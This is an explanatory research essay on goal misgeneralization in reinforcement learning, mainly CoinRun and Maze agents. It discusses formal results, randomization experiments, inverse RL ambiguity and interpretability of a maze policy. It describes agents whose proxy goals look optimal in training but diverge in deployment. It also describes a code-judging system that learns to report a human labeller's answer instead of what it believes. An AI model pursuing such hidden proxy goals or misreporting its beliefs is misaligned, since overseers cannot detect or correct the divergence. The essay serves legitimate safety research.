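The proof constructs such a policy. In every level, the policy does something that is best for the proxy goal. In distinguishing levels, where there may be several ways of doing this, it picks one that costs more than C on the intended goal. Its training return is a weighted average over the two kinds of level:

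V_goal(π; training) = α · (average on distinguishing levels) + (1 − α) · (average on non-distinguishing levels)

The policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels, because whatever is best for the proxy there is also best for the intended goal. It can lose at most 1 on distinguishing levels, since returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, and so at most ε. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so its average loss is at least β·C.

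As a made-up example, let α be 0.01, β be 1 and C be 0.5. The policy then scores within 0.01 of the best possible return in training and loses more than 0.5 in deployment. Someone who looked only at training scores would have trouble telling it from a policy that pursues the intended goal.

### Possible and likely

Theorem 1 shows that such a policy exists and that training to within ε does not rule it out, but it does not show that training will find it. A policy that pursues the intended goal everywhere also meets the training criterion, and the paper states that it does not model which of the two a network would learn.

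The theorem assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so the policy may do one thing in ordinary levels and something unrelated in distinguishing ones. When α is 0, the same reasoning yields a policy that collects every coin in training and stands still whenever the coin has moved. That policy is just as good by the training criterion, but no one has reported a CoinRun agent that does this. The agents run right because a network that has learned to do so in 100,000 levels tends to do the same in similar ones, and the theorem does not account for this tendency.

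Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. The training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not in the test. They call both conditions weak because almost any realistic task meets them, but they stress that meeting both does not guarantee a failure. In their view, whether the agent fails depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others. They expect agents to learn a proxy when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal does or gives more frequent feedback.

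Goal misgeneralization can be possible without being likely. As a rough calculation, suppose the generator moves the coin in 2% of training levels. In the replication by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, an agent trained on ordinary levels still collected about 59% of randomly placed coins. Such an agent would therefore miss around 41% of the coins in 2% of levels, or about 0.8 coins in every hundred levels. The better agents in the 2018 study missed about two coins in every hundred ordinary levels, so the agent would lose less reward from the wrong goal than from ordinary mistakes. With ε at 0.02, the theorem allows goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of levels made it much less common.

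The likely reason is that PPO has no threshold below which rewards stop affecting training. ε describes how good the policy is when training ends. During training, each missed coin still shifts the policy slightly towards coins, and ordinary levels don't reverse that shift, because heading for the coin earns the full reward there too. These small shifts can add up over 200 million timesteps. They are not always enough to prevent goal misgeneralization, which still occurred at small but non-zero values of α in the maze experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

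### Rare levels and absent levels

The difference between a small α and an α of exactly 0 matters more than the numbers suggest. A policy's total loss in training is its average loss on distinguishing levels times α, plus its average loss on the other levels times 1 − α. Neither part can be negative. If the total is at most ε, then

average loss on distinguishing levels ≤ ε / α

With α at 0.02 and ε at 0.001, a policy can lose at most 0.05 on average in the distinguishing levels that occur in training. A policy that mostly ignores the coin would lose far more, so training that gets this close to the optimum must find a different policy. As long as α is above zero, better optimization reduces ε and lowers the limit. But the limit applies only to the kinds of distinguishing level that occur in training, so an agent could still fail on other kinds in deployment.

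When α is 0, the condition α ≤ ε holds even if ε is 0, so a perfect learning algorithm could still return a policy that pursues the proxy goal. Such a policy is exactly optimal in training, so training for longer cannot help. A larger network or a better algorithm might happen to generalize differently, but the reward does not favor that outcome.

More levels from the same generator do not help either if α is 0. A set of N levels contains αN distinguishing ones on average. If α were 0.02, the 100,000 levels used for CoinRun would include about 2,000. If α is 0, even 100 million levels would include none. Training on many levels could therefore protect the CoinRun agents well against memorizing levels but poorly against learning the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues write that the usual diversity of levels is not sufficient and that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

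More levels help when distinguishing levels are rare rather than impossible. If α is 0.001, a training set of 500 levels, the standard number for hard Procgen games, has about a 61% chance of containing no distinguishing levels (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). An agent trained on a set without them is in the same position as one whose generator never produces them. Expanding the set to 100,000 levels would add about a hundred distinguishing levels. It therefore matters whether such levels are missing by chance or because the generator's code rules them out, but the training scores look the same in both cases.

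The same difference limits methods that search for informative levels. Theorem 2 of the paper shows that an agent trained on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible return would avoid goal misgeneralization if the search can reach distinguishing levels. The designers don't need to know the proxy goal in advance, but they must be able to train on distinguishing levels once they find them, with correct rewards in those levels. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the paper suggests that other approaches may be necessary, such as an agent that can ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

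### Four candidate goals

Whether a level is distinguishing depends on the proxy, so a generator can have a large α for one proxy and an α of 0 for another. Suppose that in a simplified CoinRun the coin is the only yellow object and the only round object, and that it is always at the right-hand end. An agent that reliably collects it might be pursuing the coin, the right-hand end, the yellow object or the round object. The training levels do not separate any two of these goals.

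| Pair of goals | What has to vary | A level that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and right end | Position | A yellow coin halfway along |
| Yellow thing and right end | Position | A yellow coin halfway along |
| Round thing and right end | Position | A yellow coin halfway along |
| Coin and yellow thing | Colour | A red coin halfway along |
| Round thing and yellow thing | Colour | A red coin halfway along |
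| Coin and round thing | Shape | A round object that is not a coin |

Moving the coin separates the goal of reaching the right-hand end from the goals of reaching the coin, the yellow thing and the round thing. It doesn't separate those three from each other, however often the coin moves, because the coin is still the yellow thing and the round thing in every level. Varying the coin's colour as well separates the yellow thing from the other two. The coin and the round thing remain indistinguishable until the generator produces a round object that is not a coin or a coin that is not round.

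For training, only the pairs of possible goals that include the coin matter, because the coin earns the reward. If the coin moves, an agent that heads for the right-hand end loses reward whether or not the levels separate the yellow thing from the round thing. The other pairs matter for predicting what an agent with a wrong goal will do. Langosco and colleagues found a case like this in a maze where the goal object's position varied but its colour and shape did not, and the agent mostly followed the colour.

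In a level with a red coin and nothing yellow, every policy is equally good for an agent that wants the yellow thing. The level is distinguishing by the definition, because one of those policies ignores the coin. But the agent's actual behavior depends on what it does by default when it has nothing to pursue. If it runs to the right-hand end and the red coin is there, it gets the full reward. A level with a red coin in one place and a yellow crate in another is a better test, because an agent that wants the yellow thing then has a reason to go to the crate instead.

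This also means that varying each feature separately may not be enough. Suppose the generator sometimes moves the coin and sometimes paints it red, but never does both in the same level. Consider the combined goal "go to the yellow thing, or to the right-hand end if nothing is yellow". It leads to the coin in every level:

| Level | Combined goal leads to | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow coin at the end | The coin | Full |
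| Yellow coin halfway along | The coin | Full |
| Red coin at the end | The end, where the coin is | Full |
| Red coin halfway along | The end, without the coin | None |

An agent with this goal loses reward only in levels where the coin is both red and moved. If the generator moves the coin in 2% of levels and, independently, changes its colour in 2%, both happen in 0.04%, or about 40 levels in 100,000. Training could easily produce a policy that uses whichever cue is available, since both cues predicted the reward whenever they were present, although a network might be less likely to learn this combined goal than a simpler one.

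### Working out a goal from behaviour

Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour poses a similar problem. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to find the reward function an agent is optimizing, given its environment and its optimal behaviour there. Usually, many reward functions fit. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish the ambiguity that experiments can remove from the ambiguity that no experiment can.

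They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number a and adding a constant c to each of them changes nothing about which policies are best:

R and a·R + c are equivalent, for any a > 0

For example, four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to the same states with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The choice is like that between dollars and cents. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They also include a reward that is the same everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal and so fits anything an agent does. They regard this kind of ambiguity as superficial. But in games like CoinRun, where taking the coin ends the episode, adding a constant reward to every timestep of play would encourage the agent to put off taking the coin. The equivalence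 holds only if the constant continues to accrue after the game has ended.

Two reward functions are experimentally unidentifiable when they would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those the observer has seen. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may give a smaller reward, with the agent passing through y whenever that does not lengthen its path to x. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the original grid. Rearranging the walls shows that y is rewarding too, and another arrangement shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

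An experimenter who could build any environment would need relatively few to measure how much an agent values each state. Amin and Singh's method first has the agent choose between pairs of states, halving the candidates for the best state each round, and finds the worst state in the same way. It then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. Because the method can test all the states at once, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the required precision. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, it needs about 20 environments.

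No real experimenter or level generator has this freedom, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who must choose from a fixed set of environments. The most such an experimenter can do is try every environment in the set, and any reward functions that still agree after that will remain indistinguishable. Amin and Singh tested this setting in 10-by-10 mazes where they could only add and remove walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best of their methods that used a single maze had an error of more than 5 on some square.

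A generator with fixed features is a restricted set of environments of this kind. If the coin never moves, observing the agent in every level the generator can produce will not show whether its goal is the coin or the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues cite Amin and Singh for this reason and describe goal misgeneralization as a similar problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. However, an observer in inverse reinforcement learning knows the behaviour and tries to infer the reward, while designers training an agent know the reward but cannot determine from it how the agent will behave in other levels.

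An agent with no preferences illustrates this difference. Its reward is constant, which is consistent with any behaviour, so an observer can never rule it out. Training rules out such a goal at once, because standing still is optimal for it but earns nothing in an ordinary CoinRun level.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) reached much the same idea in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* while working on a different problem, how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes. Their environment is a network of variables that influence one another. Changing some of these variables, such as the position of a coin, gives a new distribution, and developers can train on only some of the possible distributions.

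A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, on every training distribution, both goals have the same set of optimal policies. This is stricter than the condition for non-distinguishing levels, which requires only that whatever is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. For example, when the upper and lower routes to a coin are equally short, an agent that pursues "reach the coin by the upper route" instead of "reach the coin" is never penalized in training. But the environment is not ambiguous between these goals, because taking the lower route is optimal only for "reach the coin".

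Friedl and colleagues define goal misgeneralization similarly strictly. An agent misgeneralizes if it is optimal for the training objective on all the training distributions but, on some new distributions, is optimal for another goal and does very badly on the training objective. This describes an ideal case in which no failure is due to incompetence. No CoinRun agent fully meets the definition, since even good ones sometimes die in ordinary levels.

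Their Lemma 1 then corresponds to Theorem 1 with α and ε both zero. Suppose the training environment is ambiguous between the training objective and another goal, and that on some new distribution every policy that is optimal for the other goal does very badly on the training objective. Because of the ambiguity, an agent that is optimal for the other goal everywhere is also optimal for the training objective throughout training, but it does very badly on that objective on the new distribution. If the training method could return any agent that is optimal in training, it could return this one.

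The lemma depends mostly on the last condition. Friedl and colleagues call a training method that meets it indifferent, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce either agent. PPO with a particular network is surely not equally likely to produce both. It has a consistent bias, which is why agents trained from different random seeds all ran past the coin. But the developers did not choose that bias and had no good way of knowing it in advance. The lemma is best understood as describing what the developers are entitled to conclude from optimal training performance. It would not apply if they had independent evidence that their method favours the intended goal.

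In one of the paper's examples, developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If the engineer labels every training example correctly, "say what is true" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. The two goals require different answers when code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The engineer's accuracy is fixed across the training data, much like the coin's position in CoinRun, and adding more examples that the engineer can judge correctly doesn't change that.

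Adding harder examples is riskier here than moving a coin. If the engineer gets some of them wrong in a way the system can learn to predict, the two goals do earn different rewards in training, but the wrong one earns more. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every optimal agent in this situation gives the engineer's answer even when it believes something else. Examples that distinguish the goals help only if their rewards are correct. CoinRun meets this requirement easily, because the game registers when the agent touches the coin, wherever the generator has put it.

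## How much randomization of the coin's position was needed

A CoinRun agent that trains only on levels with the coin at the end never loses reward by ignoring the coin. When some levels place the coin elsewhere, ignoring it loses reward, but Theorem 1 does not establish how large the loss must be before training produces an agent that pursues the coin. Researchers have varied the loss by changing how often the goal object is placed away from its usual position and how far away it can be.

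### A moved coin in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the generator placed the coin at random during training. In the other levels, the coin stayed next to the end wall. They measured goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins, and capability failures in each agent's own training environment.

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Higher shares reduced it further, so 2% cannot have removed the problem completely. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* later cited the experiment as showing that 2% "prevents" goal misgeneralization, which is a little stronger than the original claim. It also pointed out that Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%, so the smallest effective share in CoinRun could be well below 2%.

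In the paper's other Procgen experiments, the agents never see the changed environment before the test. Here, every agent except those trained at 0% had already seen some randomly placed coins. The experiment shows that a little experience with moved coins helps a lot, which is different from showing that agents can cope with something entirely new.

When the coin is placed randomly in 2% of levels, an agent that ignores it loses very little reward. The random right-mover in the 2023 replication missed 44.5% of randomly placed coins. An agent that missed the same proportion would miss the coin in about 0.9% of all episodes. Because a coin is worth 10, its average loss would be about 0.09 per episode. Even an agent that missed every randomly placed coin would lose an average of only 0.2 per episode.

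### Why so small a loss might be enough

Langosco and colleagues do not explain how such a small loss could change what the agent learned. Any explanation is conjecture, but the way PPO works and the rules of the game suggest one.

The average loss is small because only a few episodes have large losses, but each of those losses affects PPO's updates. An agent that runs past the coin to the end wall gets no reward where the critic predicted nearly 10.

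Episodes like this also last much longer than others. CoinRun does not end when the agent reaches the wall, so an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level until it dies or 1,000 timesteps have passed. Suppose that it survives, and that an ordinary episode takes 100 timesteps, the average in the 2018 study. The 0.9% of episodes with a missed coin would then make up a much larger share of the training data:

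0.9 × 1,000 / (0.9 × 1,000 + 99.1 × 100) ≈ 0.08

That is about 8% of all timesteps. If ordinary episodes took 200 timesteps, it would be about 4%.

Assuming 100 timesteps per episode, the training run contains about 1.9 million episodes. Around 37,000 of them are in levels with a moved coin, and an agent that kept ignoring the coin would miss it in about 16,000 of those. Each round of PPO updates uses 65,536 timesteps, or roughly 600 episodes, so a typical round would include about five misses. Misses become rarer as the agent improves.

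The misses also add images of the end wall with no coin beside it to the critic's training data, which never happens when the coin is fixed. After a miss, the wall may be on the screen for hundreds of timesteps without any reward. The coin is the obvious feature that separates these images from those in ordinary levels, so a critic that uses it will make better predictions. Running past a visible coin then lowers the critic's estimate, and PPO makes the agent less likely to do it.

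If this account is right, the critic of an agent trained with the coin moved in 2% of levels should give higher values to images with a coin than to similar images without one. Langosco and colleagues found no such difference in the critic they examined, but they did not report this comparison for the agents trained with moved coins.

### Smaller shares in three maze games

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested much smaller shares, from 0.001% to 10%, in three maze games. Like the CoinRun experiment, it used domain randomization, which means training on levels drawn from a fixed random distribution.

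Cheese in the Corner is the 13-by-13 maze in which the cheese is usually in the top left corner, but in distinguishing levels it can be anywhere. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish usually share a square, which varies from level to level. The distinguishing levels place them independently, and collecting either one ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish loses its chance of getting the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the mouse gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. Most levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, but the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that collects keys for their own sake wastes time.

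In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, agents kept pursuing the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. The table gives these shares as approximate numbers of levels for the two cheese games. The estimates assume that each of the 256 parallel copies of the game gets a new level in every round of training, or about 1.6 million levels in 200 million timesteps.

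| Share of distinguishing levels | Number of distinguishing levels | Goal misgeneralization in Cheese in the Corner | Goal misgeneralization in Cheese on a Dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 156,000 | No | No |
| 1% | 15,600 | Yes | No |
| 0.1% | 1,560 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01% | 156 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.001% | 16 | Yes | Yes |

Agents in Keys and Chests trained for twice as long, so the same share corresponds to about twice as many levels. The agents that failed were still capable, since they scored highly on the proxy goal.

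These results show that a small share of distinguishing levels does not reliably prevent goal misgeneralization. In Cheese in the Corner, more than 15,000 such levels were not enough when they made up only 1% of training. This also suggests that the CoinRun result is not fully explained by the length of episodes in which the agent misses the coin. A mouse that waits in an empty corner stays in the maze until the limit of 128 timesteps, usually far longer than the walk to the cheese, so failures should take up a disproportionate share of the data in this game too.

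Differences in the training settings make it hard to compare the thresholds with CoinRun directly. The CoinRun agents had a learning rate ten times as high, so each update could change the network more. Their entropy bonus, which encourages an agent to vary its actions, was also ten times as high as in the two cheese games. More varied actions make an agent more likely to come across cheese in an unexpected place. But Keys and Chests used the same entropy bonus as CoinRun and still needed about 10% randomization, so less exploration doesn't fully explain the difference either.

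The shift from one goal to the other is also gradual. For Cheese in the Corner, the paper reports tests of trained agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the cheese's position. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels found the cheese in more positions. An agent near the threshold may therefore appear to have learned either the intended goal or the proxy, depending on where the cheese is in the test.

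### How visible the proxy is

The 1% threshold in Cheese on a Dish depends on how many times the dish is repeated in the agent's input. In these games, the input is a stack of 15-by-15 grids, called channels, in which each cell is either on or off. One channel shows the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese, but the main experiments used six identical channels for the dish. The extra copies were meant to make the network more likely to rely on the dish and so produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization.

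When the dish, like the cheese, had only one channel, agents were somewhat robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Extra channels made agents trained with domain randomization much more likely to go for the dish. These channels are copies that add no information and leave the levels and rewards unchanged, so α stays the same, but they make the wrong cue easier for the network to learn.

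The threshold therefore depends on both the generator and how prominent the proxy is in the agent's input. In CoinRun, the end wall is much larger on the screen than the coin. A larger coin or a less conspicuous wall might lower the share of randomized levels needed, but the published experiments did not vary either.

### Training for longer

Theorem 1 suggests that longer training, by reducing ε, should also lower the threshold. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested this in Cheese on a Dish by extending training with domain randomization from 200 million to 1.5 billion timesteps, with three random seeds. With a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. With smaller shares, the extra training helped progressively less, and even 1.5 billion timesteps did not match what most of the paper's regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

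The result at 0.1% is consistent with the idea that the outcome depends on how many distinguishing levels the agent meets. By the same estimate as in the table, an agent at 0.1% meets about 11,700 of them in 1.5 billion timesteps, close to the 15,600 it meets at 1% in the shorter run. At 0.01%, it meets only about 1,170 in the longer run. If only the number of distinguishing levels mattered, an agent at 0.01% would need about 20 billion timesteps to match the agent at 1%. It may well need more, since the network has more time to settle on the proxy between distinguishing levels.

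### Coins in the last fifth of the level

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level, rather than the share of levels with a randomly placed coin. They chose the coin's horizontal position at random from a range that always included the end, then dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. They widened this range in steps to produce training environments that went from a coin fixed at the end to one that could be anywhere along the level.

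An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. To do this, it had to generalize to positions far outside those it had trained on, whereas the randomly placed coins in the 2% experiment could be anywhere the agent could reach.

The 20% is a distance and the 2% is a share of levels, so the two cannot be compared. The 20% experiment varied the coin's position in every level. The paper describes the positions as 10% of the level's length apart, which would put the coin 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along, and so short of the end in two thirds of the levels. If an agent that ignored the coin missed it in 44.5% of those levels, it would lose about 3 points out of 10 per episode, more than thirty times the loss in the 2% experiment. The true miss rate for these positions could be quite different, but the agent clearly had a much stronger incentive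 to find the coin.

Shah and colleagues also trained their agent with V-MPO, another algorithm that trains a policy together with value estimates. They used almost 100 million levels instead of 100,000 and averaged their results over ten random seeds. Their network included an LSTM, a recurrent component that gave the agent a form of memory.

Unlike the agents of Langosco and colleagues, this agent had a memory and could in principle remember a coin that had scrolled off the screen. But when it trained with the coin fixed at the end of the level, it still ran past coins placed elsewhere. Making the coin invisible barely changed its average reward, which suggests that it collected moved coins almost entirely by accident. The 2023 replication did not include this comparison.

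An agent trained with coins in the last fifth of the level could have learned to run to that section and only then look for the coin. This strategy would have worked about as well in training but failed when the coin was near the middle. The training levels gave the agent little reason to prefer looking for the coin throughout the level, but it learned to do so, and this behavior generalized.

One possible reason is that the camera follows the player. A coin on a platform halfway along the level can look much like one near the end, and the image doesn't directly show how far the player has come. A network that has learned to approach coins in one part of the level may therefore approach them elsewhere without learning anything new. This is conjecture, but the result was different in Maze, where the agent sees the whole level.

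### Cheese near the corner

In their Maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right of the maze. They varied the size of the region from 1, which fixes the cheese in the corner, to 16, and tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze.

Larger regions improved performance, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner was no longer a perfect strategy in training. In a region of 5 by 5 squares, for example, the cheese is usually not in the corner square, so an agent that went straight there and stopped would fail in most training levels.

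But the agent could still head for the top right corner and turn towards the cheese once it got near. For this goal, nearly all the training levels are non-distinguishing, because the cheese is always close to the corner and the detour is short. Placing the cheese within a larger region makes the detour longer and gives the agent more reason to look for the cheese from the start. Counting how often the cheese is outside the corner would not show this, because the share of distinguishing levels can be high for "go to the corner" and close to zero for "go towards the corner, then to the cheese".

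The same kind of combined goal was available in CoinRun when the coin was always in the last fifth, but the agents there generalized well. The difference may be that an agent in Maze can see where each square is relative to the whole maze, which makes "top right" easy to learn. The experiments also used different games, algorithms and networks, any of which could have contributed.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* repeated the idea in Cheese in the Corner but combined the two kinds of randomization. Most levels kept the cheese in the corner, and a fixed share placed it somewhere in a surrounding region, which ranged from the corner square to the whole maze. Agents trained with domain randomization did badly even when the region was the whole maze, as they did for every other region size, so the share of these levels was evidently too small for the region to make a difference.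 The experiment therefore does not show how the two kinds of randomization trade off when levels that put the cheese outside the corner are more common.

### What a maze agent's network tracks

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined in detail one of the Maze agents of Langosco and colleagues. The agent had trained with the cheese in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which detect the same local patterns at every position in an image.

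With the cheese anywhere in the maze, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right corner in others. Occasionally, it reached neither. To find out whether the choice was predictable, Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, a point where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, using three distances:

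- the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese

The agent reached the cheese, the intended goal, in 71.4% of mazes, which is also the accuracy of always predicting that it would. The model based on the three distances was right in 82.4% of mazes. The distances therefore account for some of the agent's choices, but not all of them.

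The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. If the agent considered only the number of steps, straight-line distance would not have improved the prediction. Mini and colleagues conclude that being visually close to the cheese leads the agent to pursue it, and they report mostly consistent results in more than a dozen other networks trained with different cheese regions.

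The 5-by-5 region produced an agent that responded to both the cheese and the corner, with the outcome depending on the maze, so a certain amount of randomization may not simply switch an agent from the wrong goal to the right one. The CoinRun agents trained with the coin moved in 2% of levels could be similarly mixed. A high success rate would fit an agent that no longer runs right for its own sake, but it would also fit one that runs right by default and turns aside for coins it sees. Telling them apart would require a test in which running right conflicts with getting the coin, such as a level where the coin is visible but a long walk to the left.

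Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network for a representation of the cheese's location. About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By inspecting these grids, they found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. Picking channels by eye can lead to mistakes, so they tested whether these channels affected what the agent did.

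They ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in the 11 channels with values from another. If the channels mainly represent the cheese's location, the replacement should have little effect unless the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry the cheese's location, along with some other information that affects behaviour. The agent may also have responded to the new location in some of the other 60% of cases, since the same first step can lead towards both places.

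The agent's continued attraction to the corner was not simply a failure to detect the cheese, because the network could represent cheese well outside the region where it had appeared in training. But the agent did not always act on this representation. It went to the corresponding place when the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese near the top right, but ignored the location when they came from a maze with the cheese far from the top right.

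Mini and colleagues could steer the agent by setting a single value in one of these 11 channels to a high number. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze, although there was no cheese there. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and putting real cheese in the target square worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in ways they did not find. All three methods worked best for squares near the route to the top right corner.

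## What stays constant once the coin moves

Placing the coin at random breaks its link to the right-hand end of the level. Every level still has exactly one coin, which always looks the same, and taking it still ends the episode with a reward of 10. An agent trained on such levels may pursue the coin or something else that has always come with it, and its training score would be the same either way.

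Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, came across this kind of ambiguity a year before anyone described the CoinRun failure. They were studying how the critic of a CoinRun agent arrived at its estimates, and noticed that a coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall:

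w_coin + w_wall = 2

When coins and walls always appear together, training fixes only the sum of their weights. If the generator also produces walls without coins and coins without walls, training fixes each weight separately. But if the coin is always yellow and round, training still fixes only the sum of the weights for "yellow" and "round".

### An inventory for CoinRun and Maze

The table lists eight features that stay fixed in CoinRun, Maze or both when the goal object's position is random. "Coin" also stands for the cheese in Maze.

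| Fixed feature | Goals it merges | Level that would separate them | Closest test by Langosco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal object's picture | Get the coin; get the yellow thing; get the round thing | A red coin and a yellow crate in different places | A yellow gem and a red line in Maze |
| A single goal object | Get one coin; get every coin | Several coins, none of which ends the level | Changed numbers of keys and chests in another game |
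| A reachable goal object | Get the coin; get as close to a coin as possible | One coin behind a nearby wall and another within reach further away | None |
| Coin and reward arrive together | Get the coin; get the reward | A coin that visibly earns nothing | None |
| Taking the coin ends the level | Get the coin; finish alive before time runs out | A nearby exit that ends the level without a reward | None |
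| The player starts at the far left (CoinRun) | Get the coin; search to the right and take any coin on the way | A start in the middle, with the coin to the left | None |
| The player is at the centre of the image (CoinRun) | Reach the coin; bring the coin to the centre of the image | A camera that keeps the player left of centre | None |
| One route between any two points (Maze) | Take the shortest route to the cheese; take any route that does not double back | A maze with a short route and a long one | None |

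The coin's image stays the same, although the generator varies other artwork. Hilton and colleagues' list of CoinRun's objects includes several colours for the player and several images for the enemies, but no alternatives for the coin. Their agent's critic recognised coins fairly loosely. In one level, its estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single timestep because a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background was next to a wall. The agent's behaviour did not change, and such mistakes are too rare in ordinary levels for training to do much to correct them.

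The number of coins is hard to vary on its own because taking one ends the episode. Adding a second coin would show only which one the agent tends to take. To test whether its goal is to collect every coin, the designers would also have to change the rule that ends the level. The older game CoinRun-Platforms has several coins, but it has its own reward rule, and agents learned it from scratch.

Reachability is a special case because an agent learns nothing from a level whose only coin is walled off. Such a level could still test what an agent does when it cannot reach its goal. A training level with a walled-off coin also needs a second coin within reach, so that an agent that merely stays close to the nearest coin loses reward.

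Even a randomly placed coin is never to the agent's left at the start, because the agent starts at the far left of the level. Hilton and colleagues note that in the ordinary game, coins never appear in the left half of the image. With random placement, they appear there only after the agent has gone past them. If the agent started in the middle of a level, with the coin off the screen to the left, it would probably run the wrong way. But this would be weak evidence about its goal, since even an agent whose goal was the coin would have no information about which direction to search.

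Maze uses Kruskal's algorithm to generate mazes without loops, so there is only one route to the cheese. An agent can therefore find the cheese without looking for it, by keeping the wall on its left until it has passed through every square. It wastes a lot of time in dead ends, but with a discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 100 steps reduces the reward by only about 10%. In a maze with loops, an agent following the same rule can miss cheese that lies beside a detached block of wall. Chaser, another Procgen game, uses Kruskal's algorithm and then removes walls until no dead ends remain, so Procgen already has most of the code for mazes with loops.

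### How an episode ends

It is tempting to say that a CoinRun agent might simply have learned to end the episode. But a CoinRun episode can end in three ways, and only one of them earns a reward:

| What ends the episode | Reward | Fits "end the episode quickly" | Fits "finish alive before time runs out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player takes the coin | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| The player dies | 0 | Yes | No |
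| 1,000 timesteps pass | 0 | No | No |

An agent whose goal was to end the episode quickly would jump into the first chasm and get no reward, so ordinary levels with hazards already distinguish this goal from getting the coin. The goal "finish alive before time runs out" matches the reward in every row, and still does wherever the generator puts the coin.

In Maze, even the simpler goal still leads to the same behavior as the intended one. Cobbe and colleagues describe no hazards there, so an episode appears to end only when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time. A mouse trying to end the episode as soon as possible would go straight to the cheese.

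An exit that ends the level without a reward would separate the goal "finish alive" from the goal "get the coin". Suppose the exit is 50 steps away and the coin is 200. An agent that values finishing at 1, with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, gets 0.95 from the exit and 0.82 from the coin, so it should take the exit. But an agent that has never seen an exit might not know what it does, and so might ignore it whatever its goal is. The level would therefore be useful for training, where the agent could learn that exits earn nothing, but much less useful for testing an agent that is already trained.

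It is similarly difficult to test whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the reward. An experimenter could make the coin worthless in the test levels, but the agents in these experiments see only the image and have stopped learning, so they would behave exactly as before. The test would need a visible sign of reward that the agents already knew from training, such as a score on the screen. Without one, an agent trying to get the coin would behave the same as one trying to get the reward in any level where the coin is the only object these agents have learned to associate with reward.

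### Why designers keep these features fixed

Levels have to be solvable, and the easiest way to ensure this is often to hold something fixed. In Climber, enemies cannot appear where they would make a level impossible. Keeping a game simple can also leave features fixed. The standard generators for CaveFlyer and Jumper prune paths that do not lead to the goal, and Cobbe and colleagues remove this step only in the variants meant to test memory. Pruning keeps an agent without memory from wandering around dead ends, but it also makes following the passage a better substitute for finding the goal.

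Cobbe and colleagues wanted games in which success depends mostly on recognizing important objects and responding with the right movements, and in which ordinary agents make good progress within 200 million timesteps. Changing the positions of saws and platforms from level to level tests those skills. Changing the coin's shape in every level would make the game harder to learn without testing an agent's jumping any better.

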